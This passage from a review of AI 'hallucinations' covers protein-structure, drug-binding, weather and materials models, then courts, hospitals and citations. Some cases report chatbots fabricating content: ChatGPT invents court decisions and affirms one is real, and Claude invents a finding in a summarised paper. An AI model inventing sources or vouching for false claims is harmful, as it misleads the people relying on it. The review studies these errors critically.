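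*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a later review from 2026, states that AlphaFold 3 in some cases predicts ordered structures for 22% of disordered residues. If this is the same 22%, the review has changed its meaning by leaving out the opposite error, predicting disorder for ordered residues.

The institute's claim also needs better support, since "rare" is hard to test without a percentage. Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, a larger comparison of how well many programs identify disordered residues in 319 proteins. With each residue's exposure in the predicted structure as the signal, AlphaFold 2 had an AUROC of 0.950 and AlphaFold 3 had 0.947 (0.5 is no better than guessing), a difference that was not statistically significant. If AlphaFold 3 often turned disordered regions into compact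 structures, it should have done noticeably worse than AlphaFold 2 on this measure.

Confidence was a slightly weaker signal of disorder in AlphaFold 3. Mehdiabadi and colleagues found that it often gave higher scores to regions where AlphaFold 2 had been less confident. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) found that the two versions' scores detected disorder about equally well in single proteins, but results for groups of proteins were less predictable.

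Such results also depend heavily on how unlabelled residues are treated. In the 319-protein test, a residue counted as ordered only if it appeared in an experimental structure, which excluded 38% of residues as uncertain. In another test, every residue without a disorder label counted as ordered, and neither version of AlphaFold reached the top ten. DisProt's labels are incomplete, so some apparent errors may be real disorder that nobody has recorded.

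### Regions that fold only with a partner

AlphaFold 2 assigns confident structures, with a pLDDT of at least 70, to nearly 15% of the residues in human regions that a program predicts to be disordered from their sequence. In human regions with experimental evidence of disorder, the share is almost 30%.

Some of these structures do form under certain conditions. For example, AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts a long helix in alpha-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which can track moving molecules, shows no stable structure when the protein is alone in solution. But when it attaches to small fatty bubbles that resemble cell membranes, roughly its first 100 residues do form a long helix.

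AlphaFold 2 also gave confident scores to about 60% of the residues in roughly 350 regions known to fold only under certain conditions. At most 4% of the disordered regions for which it predicted confident structures closely resemble a sequence in the Protein Data Bank, so it could not simply have copied most of those structures. These regions tend to vary less between species than other disordered regions, so AlphaFold 2 may have inferred their structures from related sequences.

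The test measured how many regions already known to fold received high confidence, so it doesn't show that 60% of confident structures in disordered regions are correct for some condition. The reverse test would require finding out, region by region, whether those not already known to fold ever do.

Whether alpha-synuclein's predicted helix is a hallucination depends on the question being asked, as it did with the generated cat pictures. The helix broadly describes the protein on a membrane, but not the protein alone. AlphaFold 2 doesn't indicate which of the two its output describes, so a user could easily mistake the helix for the protein's permanent shape.

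The prediction for another protein, 4E-BP2, is wrong under either reading. It folds into one shape after a cell adds phosphate groups to it. Without them, the protein can form a helix when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold 2 combined parts of both shapes in a single structure, although the two don't occur together.

AlphaFold 3 accepts partner molecules as input, which should help to distinguish a protein's bound state from its unbound state. When Gopalan and Narayanan added the usual partners of 17 proteins, the classification as ordered or disordered stayed the same for 89% of residues. This suggests that AlphaFold 3 often predicts something like the bound state even when the user supplies the protein alone.

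### Physics or recall in drug binding

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Traditional docking programs take a known protein structure and search for a position where the drug fits. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models instead predict the protein and the drug together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position on PoseBusters, a widely used test.

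A model could do this by learning which atoms attract or repel each other, or by recalling similar pairs from its training data. For PoseBusters, Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version without any structure released after September 2019, and the test structures date from 2021 or later. This prevents exact copying, but a test structure can still be very similar to one in the training data.

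Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, assembled 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, released after the training cutoffs of four leading models. They conclude that the models "largely memorize ligand poses", the positions in which small molecules bind. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from this test and another. Co-folding models can outperform traditional docking, but they do better with molecules that appear often in experimental structures than with drug-like molecules that are poorly represented in the training data.

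Researchers can also test directly whether a model has learned physics by replacing the pocket's residues with ones that block the space or remove a helpful electric charge, so that the molecule should no longer fit. In 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* reported that models still tended to place molecules in such pockets, despite clearly unfavourable contacts. In some cases the molecule moved partly out of place, so the models responded somewhat to the changes. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) interprets the results as interpolation within the training distribution.

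The altered proteins are a severe test. A model that searches for related sequences will still find the relatives of the original protein, with their pockets intact, and these may outweigh the few changed residues. The model also has to place the molecule somewhere, so its output can't show that the molecule doesn't bind. But the failure matters in practice because drug researchers need to predict the effects of small changes, such as a mutation that makes a tumour resistant to a drug.

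AlphaFold 3 also makes simpler chemical errors. Many molecules have a mirror-image form that can behave differently in the body. On the PoseBusters benchmark, the model predicted the wrong form in 4.4% of cases, although its input included the correct one and the formula used to rank its predictions penalised such mistakes.

### Consequences for drug research

A small structural error can spoil a later calculation. AlphaFold 2's structure of part of CITED2, a disordered protein that folds when it binds to a partner, differed from the experimental structure by only 1.6 ångströms on average, but one helix pointed about 90 degrees off. When researchers used docking software to fit the predicted structure to the partner, the helix collided with the partner and the resulting complex was badly wrong. The same procedure worked with the experimental structure.

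Abramson and colleagues also report an error with cereblon, a protein that thalidomide and related drugs bind to. Cereblon has an open shape on its own and a closed one with a drug attached, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. A chemist relying on the prediction could miss the change that binding causes.

Errors like these do not always make a model less useful for finding drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, a study of how small molecules bind to a coronavirus protein, describes earlier searches for new protein-binding molecules in which AlphaFold 2 models and experimental structures led to similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality. Previous tests on known molecules had favoured the experimental structures.

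The risk also depends on which part of the protein a project studies. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *DISPROTBENCH* that predictions of how proteins bind to each other were much worse in disordered regions, while drug-discovery tasks were comparatively robust. Their drug data came largely from proteins with ordered pockets, so a false helix elsewhere may do little harm. That would not apply to a project that targets a disordered region.

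The larger harms are still mostly hypothetical. Gopalan and Narayanan warn that false structures could point researchers to the wrong drug targets, delay treatments and make them more expensive, but they give no example from an actual project. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* also warns that modelling errors can waste time and money. Laboratory tests would show that many wrongly chosen molecules don't bind, which fits Rathkopf's argument that scientific workflows can keep such errors under control. But by then someone would already have paid to make and test the molecules.

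## Weather forecasts and proposed materials

Forecasters most need to predict the strongest storms, which are rare in the records, and chemists want materials that nobody has made. AI systems for both tasks therefore have to go beyond their training data. Some weather systems have underestimated extreme storms, and some materials systems have led researchers to announce "new" materials that chemists already knew.

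### Learning from reconstructed weather

Google DeepMind trained GenCast, its diffusion model for weather, to remove noise from each map in ERA5's reconstruction of past weather, given the two maps before it. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, write the probability of a whole 15-day forecast as a product of 30 such steps:

P(X₁, …, X₃₀) = P(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × P(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × P(X₃₀ | X₂₉, X₂₈)

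Here X₀ is the current weather and X₋₁ is the weather 12 hours earlier. Each step builds on earlier ones, so an early error can grow.

The team compared GenCast with the physics-based ensemble (a set of alternative forecasts) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast was significantly more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. It was also better at predicting when temperature and wind speed would exceed 99.99% of past values.

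Sampling avoids a fault of many earlier AI models, which learned to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm with winds of 200 km/h is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the air is otherwise still. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error shows winds of 100 km/h in both places, which makes the storm look too weak. This forecast is a compromise, like AlphaFold 2's loops. A GenCast sample instead shows a sharply defined storm in one of the two places.

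The predicted strength of that storm still depends on ERA5, whose grid points are about 28 kilometres apart. A cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre, and such a coarse grid smooths them out. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that ERA5 underestimates cyclones' maximum winds. A model that copies ERA5 perfectly will underestimate them too.

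### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, which takes relatively little compute to train, and measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

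The researchers prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and trained five copies of the model on each. One set left out every map with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed almost all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes, and a quarter of the data. Another set left out a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones, to test whether having less data was enough to cause a failure.

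The test covered 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which roughly corresponds to Category 5. For each of the first three training sets in the table, five copies of the model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 5,100 forecasts per set. The researchers tested the models trained on the last two sets on storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones they had removed from the training data.

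| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | about the same |
| All strong cyclones removed | much too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific only | strengthening in every storm, often to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | strengthening in every storm, often to well below 970 hPa |

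In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Models whose training data included strong cyclones forecast this intensification about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first, then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using those models would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecasts were wrong.

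When the researchers started these models from a storm stronger than any in their training data, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in that data. Yet they predicted cyclone tracks and ordinary global weather about as well as the others, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

Training on strong storms from other regions did help. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, models trained without that region's strong cyclones did about as well as models trained on all the data. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because about half of the strong-cyclone examples came from the western Pacific.

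Storms outside the tropics did not help FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones, although many in the training data had equally low pressures. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes depend on temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types. FourCastNet apparently needed examples of the same kind of storm, but they could come from a different ocean.

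Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical relationship:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and r is the distance from the storm's centre. The right side is the outward force on air circling at speed V, where f accounts for the Earth's rotation. The two sides balance in ERA5's cyclones, but in the forecasts they did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the training data included strong cyclones. A model can therefore forecast a storm's strength fairly well without reproducing this balance.

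The experiment covered one model and one type of extreme weather. The researchers expect similar models to have the same weakness, but they did not retrain GenCast or any other newer system in this way.

### Record rain and newer cyclone models

A later case supports the finding about other regions. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, according to ERA5. The training data of three AI models contained no value above 33 millimetres for that area. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast a peak of over 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

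The training data contained similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers call learning from such storms "translocation", and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker local storms. Their evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because retraining the models from scratch would have cost too much. Instead, they examined which regions influenced the forecasts and trained existing models further on altered data.

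Recent cyclone forecasts are better than the 2025 experiment might suggest. Chalumeau and colleagues tested GenCast and two newer models on 178 real cyclones from recent seasons. For storms in 2025, FGN, also from Google DeepMind, predicted locations better than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases they could compare. But FGN and GenCast still tended to underestimate peak winds, even after further training on ECMWF's operational data. Nobody had removed comparable storms from the training data, so the test doesn't show whether the models can extrapolate.

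Google DeepMind has since largely corrected the weak winds in cyclone forecasts by adding better data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on about 20 terabytes of global weather maps and only about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Three days ahead, its forecasts of maximum wind were 3.75 knots (7 km/h) more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model.

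Alet and colleagues say this result challenges the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. It does show that much of the weakness came from the data rather than a fixed limit of the method. But the added records include past strong cyclones, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that FourCastNet failed without them.

### Whether a weak forecast is a hallucination

The failed forecasts of Hurricane Lee meet the broad definition of hallucination because they were plausible and false. But "underestimate" describes the error more precisely, because the models made a real storm too weak rather than inventing one. FourCastNet is also not generative in the usual sense, because it calculates one next map instead of sampling from many possible ones. It is arguably generative under Rathkopf's broader definition, because it produces a complete, complex map that goes beyond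 its training examples.

GenCast is generative, but each run represents a possible outcome rather than a statement of fact. If 10 of 50 runs show a cyclone reaching Manila, the forecast gives a 20% chance that it will. If the cyclone turns away, that does not by itself make those 10 runs errors. Checking whether the 20% was well calibrated requires comparing many such forecasts with what happened.

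The term "hallucination" would fit better if a model repeatedly predicted cyclones that never formed or storms that were physically impossible. Chalumeau and colleagues selected only cyclones that had occurred, so their results don't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

### How models propose crystals

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) introduced MatterGen, a Microsoft diffusion model that generates unit cells. In training, the software displaces the atoms, distorts the cell and hides which element each atom is, and the network learns to reverse these changes. The training data were 607,683 structures with up to 20 atoms per cell, taken from two databases. Further training on materials with known properties lets users request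 a property such as resistance to compression.

The team called a structure "stable" if its calculated energy was low enough compared with known alternatives:

distance = E(candidate) − E(best known alternative)

A candidate's best known alternative is the material or mixture in a reference database with the same overall composition and the lowest energy. The candidate counts as stable if its energy is no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the alternative. For example, a hypothetical candidate at −5.00 electronvolts per atom would pass against an alternative at −5.06, although it could release energy by turning into the alternative. About 75% of MatterGen's structures passed this test, but only 3% had a lower energy than every known alternative.

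In *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design*, Liu, Anjah and colleagues (2026) call this distance a rough, indirect guide to whether a material can be made. Many useful materials, including some steels, are not in their lowest-energy state, and some materials with very low predicted energies are hard to produce.

A structure generated by MatterGen counted as "new" if a matching program found no match for it among about 968,000 structures from reference databases. By this test, 61% of MatterGen's structures were new.

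### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Matching is difficult when a crystal is disordered. In a crystal, disorder means that atoms of different elements share the same type of position at random, whereas a disordered protein region has no fixed shape. The proportions of the elements can often vary too, as with copper and zinc in brass. Standard energy calculations require a definite element at every position, so databases often represent a disordered material by ordered versions that may not exist.

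To test MatterGen in the laboratory, Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 candidates for each of four levels of resistance to compression, then filtered these down to 75. The team tried to make four of them and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. MatterGen's proposed structure had the two metals in separate positions, but the team reported that they were mixed at random in the sample.

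The target was 200 gigapascals, and the team's best estimate for the sample was 169, or 15.5% below the target. The team chose this value, the highest of four measurements, because the powder probably contained gaps. The average of the four was 158, which is 21% below the target and just outside the 20% margin reported in the paper's abstract.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new. It has the same structure as TaCrO₄, a disordered oxide that chemists first described in 1971. Rotating one structure by 90 degrees makes the match obvious. The reference set for checking novelty included the disordered compound, and the training data contained at least three ordered versions of it.

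Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data. Zeni and colleagues had reported one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, but their analysis implied that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible. Assuming realistic vibrations, he found about 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the equal shares in the known compound than to MatterGen's proposal. He acknowledges that his figures may also be wrong, because the team did not describe its instrument in detail.

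Nobody had previously reported the exact ratio that MatterGen proposed. Juelsholt replies that tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of such oxides, so anyone could name an almost endless number of "new" ratios. A new ratio might still matter if it gave the material better properties, but TaCrO₄, at 181 gigapascals, resists compression more strongly than the material MatterGen proposed.

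Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. They had already addressed part of his criticism in their original paper, where they described the sample as disordered and warned that some proposals might be alloys that differed only in their proportions. They had also developed a matching program for disordered structures. Among MatterGen's other published proposals, Juelsholt could identify only some iron-based oxides as probably known, and the team had flagged those itself. His case therefore shows that the novelty check failed for the one material the team made, but not that most of MatterGen's proposals were already known.

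### GNoME and A-Lab

Critics had found the same problem in two projects from 2023. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, learned from the Materials Project, a public database, and filtered candidate crystals, according to Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used robots to make predicted materials and machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret the results. Its researchers reported that it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

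The critics argued that both projects had counted ordered versions of known disordered compounds as new. Chemistry World reported in 2024 that critics of A-Lab had concluded that it discovered no new materials.

A-Lab's developers later changed their claims. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) first published their results as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but the current title has "inorganic" instead of "novel". In their *Author Correction* (2026), they acknowledge that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". According to a summary of the correction, they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. A manual reanalysis confirmed the platform's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four uncertain.

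"Hallucination" is a poor description of most of these errors. GNoME filtered candidates, and A-Lab's disputed results concerned the identification and novelty of real samples. MatterGen does generate structures, but a proposed structure becomes a false statement only when someone presents it as a real or new material. In the disputed case, the claim of novelty came from the researchers and their matching program. The model did produce the ordered arrangement of tantalum and chromium, which would be a hallucination if someone presented it as the structure of the real material. Even then, the error would be partly inherited from the training data, which already contained ordered versions of a compound that is disordered in experiments.

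### Data that simplify reality

Weather and materials models both train on data that leave out something users need. The ERA5 weather dataset smooths out the strongest winds, and crystal databases represent randomly mixed atoms as ordered structures. More data of the same kind would repeat these simplifications, and tests against such data can miss them. A model that underestimates the strongest winds as ERA5 does scores well against ERA5, and a calculation for an ordered crystal doesn't show whether its atoms will mix.

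Databases can also contain mistakes. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project listed a structure as experimentally verified for one tantalum chromium oxide, although the oxide does not form that structure at that composition.

The withheld cyclones are a different problem because the strongest storms were missing from the training data, like a birthday that appears in no document. But storms follow physical laws, so a model can learn something about a missing storm from similar ones elsewhere.

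For cyclones, a small set of direct observations corrected much of the error. Chemists also have records of disordered crystals. MatterGen's reference set included 117,652 of them, which the team used to check whether proposed materials were new, but they trained the model on ordered structures. Calculating the properties of disordered materials takes a lot of computation, though Juelsholt expects machine learning to reduce the amount needed.

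## The harm done by false text

Courts provide the best record of harm from false text, because judges check citations and publish their decisions. Most studies of false text in hospitals and universities count errors without checking whether the errors harmed anyone.

### From a prompt to a sanction

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked it for supporting case law. ChatGPT supplied decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed a brief citing them and filed it in March 2023.

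Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce them, and he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated. Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had answered yes, but that answer couldn't verify the case because both came from the same model.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to the real judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed the fake opinions. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel objected less to the lawyers' use of ChatGPT than to their standing by the cases after the court had questioned them. He also dismissed Mata's claim, because it was filed too late.

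### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. According to his description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, typically fake citations. It does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed.

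The first two totals in the table come from *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025), the third from the legal software company Vaquill, and the last from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
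| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The number of new cases each quarter may have started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. In mid-December 2025 the database listed only 690. Some of the difference probably comes from the last two weeks of that month, but he must have found many of the other cases later. If he finds as many more for recent quarters, the 19% drop between the first quarter and the third could vanish. But lawyers are using AI more. Hicks mentions a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of cases is flat or falling while use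 grows, the risk per filing has probably gone down.

The database can't be used to calculate the risk of using AI in a court filing, because it doesn't record how many filings used AI without trouble. Charlotin himself considers the cases few, "all things considered". Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because American court records are easier to search, and in October 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, and no one has counted how many such people AI has helped.

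Other lists count cases differently. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The bureau counted undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools as well as invented law. In one of its cases, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence. The officer was taken off frontline duties for this misconduct, which was serious whether or not the statement contained anything false.

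Databases of AI errors can also include incidents in which AI use was not proven. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not establish where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a database of AI incidents still included the appeal and listed generative AI as the system involved.

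### What the invented cases cost

The Nebraska court removed the two citations and the arguments attached to them from the brief. A defendant can thus lose part of an appeal through a lawyer's mistake. More often, the reported harm is financial. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Much more money was at stake in a $21 million case between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a London barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

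Somebody caught the error in these cases. It would be worse if a court based a judgment on an invented case and nobody corrected it, but a database built from errors that courts themselves found is unlikely to include such a judgment.

### A hospital records assistant

In 2026 Bodanki and colleagues posted a preprint about Epic IP Insights, an AI tool that summarises patients' records, in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements, and a program flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated, an average of about seven in the 60 statements of each summary. The title is misleading because the 12% is a share of statements, not of summaries or of occasions.

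The researchers had compared the program with doctors' judgments on 295 statements from five other summaries. The program and the doctors agreed on all but nine (96.95% agreement). If all nine were false alarms and the program erred equally often on the rest, the true rate would be nearer 9%. If all nine were real errors it had missed, the rate would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are too few to tell which is closer.

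Yesil Science gives no figures for severity, so the flagged statements could be anything from a wrong drug dose to a trivial slip. The summaries also left things out. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so this doesn't mean 94% of the information was lost, but a doctor can't tell from the summary what is missing. When the researchers generated summaries a second time, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning.

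Another hospital pilot did assess the severity of potential harm. Doctors could use AI-written summaries when they discharged patients, and they gave detailed safety feedback on 100 of them. TechTarget reports that they rated 88% as having no potential for harm. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then decided it posed no risk. Doctors noted omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

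The 2% and 12% figures measure different things. The first is the share of whole summaries in which a doctor noticed invented content, and the second is the share of single statements that a program flagged. The pilot also recorded inaccuracies in a separate category, and some of these would count as hallucinations under a broader definition.

The pilot also measured benefits. According to epocrates, doctors used the AI's text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, from above the usual cutoff for significant burnout to below it. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the whole drop, but even part of it would be worthwhile.

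People who do less work on a draft may also check it less. In a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the doctor-written ones, yet senior doctors found more errors in the summaries that began with AI. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the hospital's concern that people trust polished output and overlook its mistakes.

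None of these accounts reports an injured patient. Evidence of injury comes mostly from single cases, and the cause is often uncertain. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT gave him false advice or correctly mentioned that bromide can replace chloride for another purpose, such as cleaning.

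### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to count than medical errors, because a program can look each one up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online archives. The number of non-existent references rose sharply once language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932.

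That number is only 0.13% of the full 111 million references, or about one in 755. The true share for 2025 must be higher, because the 111 million also include references from earlier years. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career authors. Checks by archives and journals caught only a fraction of them.

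A check of one conference produced similar results. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in just over 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. That is about 1% of the papers, all of which had passed peer review. The organisers replied that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. They are right, since an experiment can be sound even if the paper's introduction cites a work that doesn't exist. Invented references do more harm in a review article, because the works it cites are its evidence.

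Invented references also distort credit. Yin found that they disproportionately name scholars who are already prominent, and men.

Consulting firms have also published invented references. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a KPMG report about AI was full of AI hallucinations, and passed on a warning from GPTZero that false citations are increasing. GPTZero profits from such warnings, but others can easily check its claims about citations. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 after an academic found references to non-existent works in the firm's report on the welfare system. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

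### Real sources, wrongly described

A reference can also point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. A search will expose an invented case in about a minute, but someone has to read a real case to find out whether it has been misdescribed.

*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an informal study of 342 entries in Charlotin's database, found invented cases or citations in 91% of them. More than half of those entries also had other errors, such as false quotations or real cases cited for something they don't establish. The 91% probably overstates how much of the problem is pure invention, because invented cases are the easiest to catch.

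Tools that search a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still misdescribe the ones they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it, so these rates don't measure how often the tools invented cases.

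Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real decisions in a filing, then learned that the quotations he attributed to them did not appear in them. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

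False text can also misrepresent research. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers, on poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary included a claim that the paper proved poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in it. Illingworth explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) that he noticed the error only because he had written the paper.

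Links don't solve this problem either. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had attached to claims about technology companies. For 34.7%, the page wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026). A page that wouldn't open may have supported the claim, so this is the rate of failed checks, not false statements.

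### Why readers miss the errors

People usually judge a stranger's competence partly by how well the stranger explains things. *Why we believe chatbots* argues that they judge chatbots the same way, taking coherence, politeness and quick replies as signs of accuracy. These signs are a poor guide with a language model because pretraining makes its false sentences as fluent as its true ones. Illingworth adds that a precise figure such as 27% makes a sentence look as if somebody had checked it.

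*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* tested how the format of a health text affects its credibility. Participants rated true and false texts, each presented as a chatbot conversation, an article or a forum discussion. They rated true texts as more credible than false ones in every format. Averaged over true and false texts, the chatbot format had no significant advantage over the article, but participants found false texts significantly more credible as a chatbot conversation than as an article. The forum discussion got the highest ratings of all, which suggests that the effect comes from conversation in general rather than from anything specific to AI.

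Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that giving users a way to verify the answers made them more sceptical. However, only about half of the 477 adults in the sample used the fact check, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian article on what appears to be the same experiment.

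Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also gave people fact-checking tools and found that some always checked while others never did. A warm tone made users agree more often with wrong answers. Users who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but this may be because careful people are more likely to consult them.

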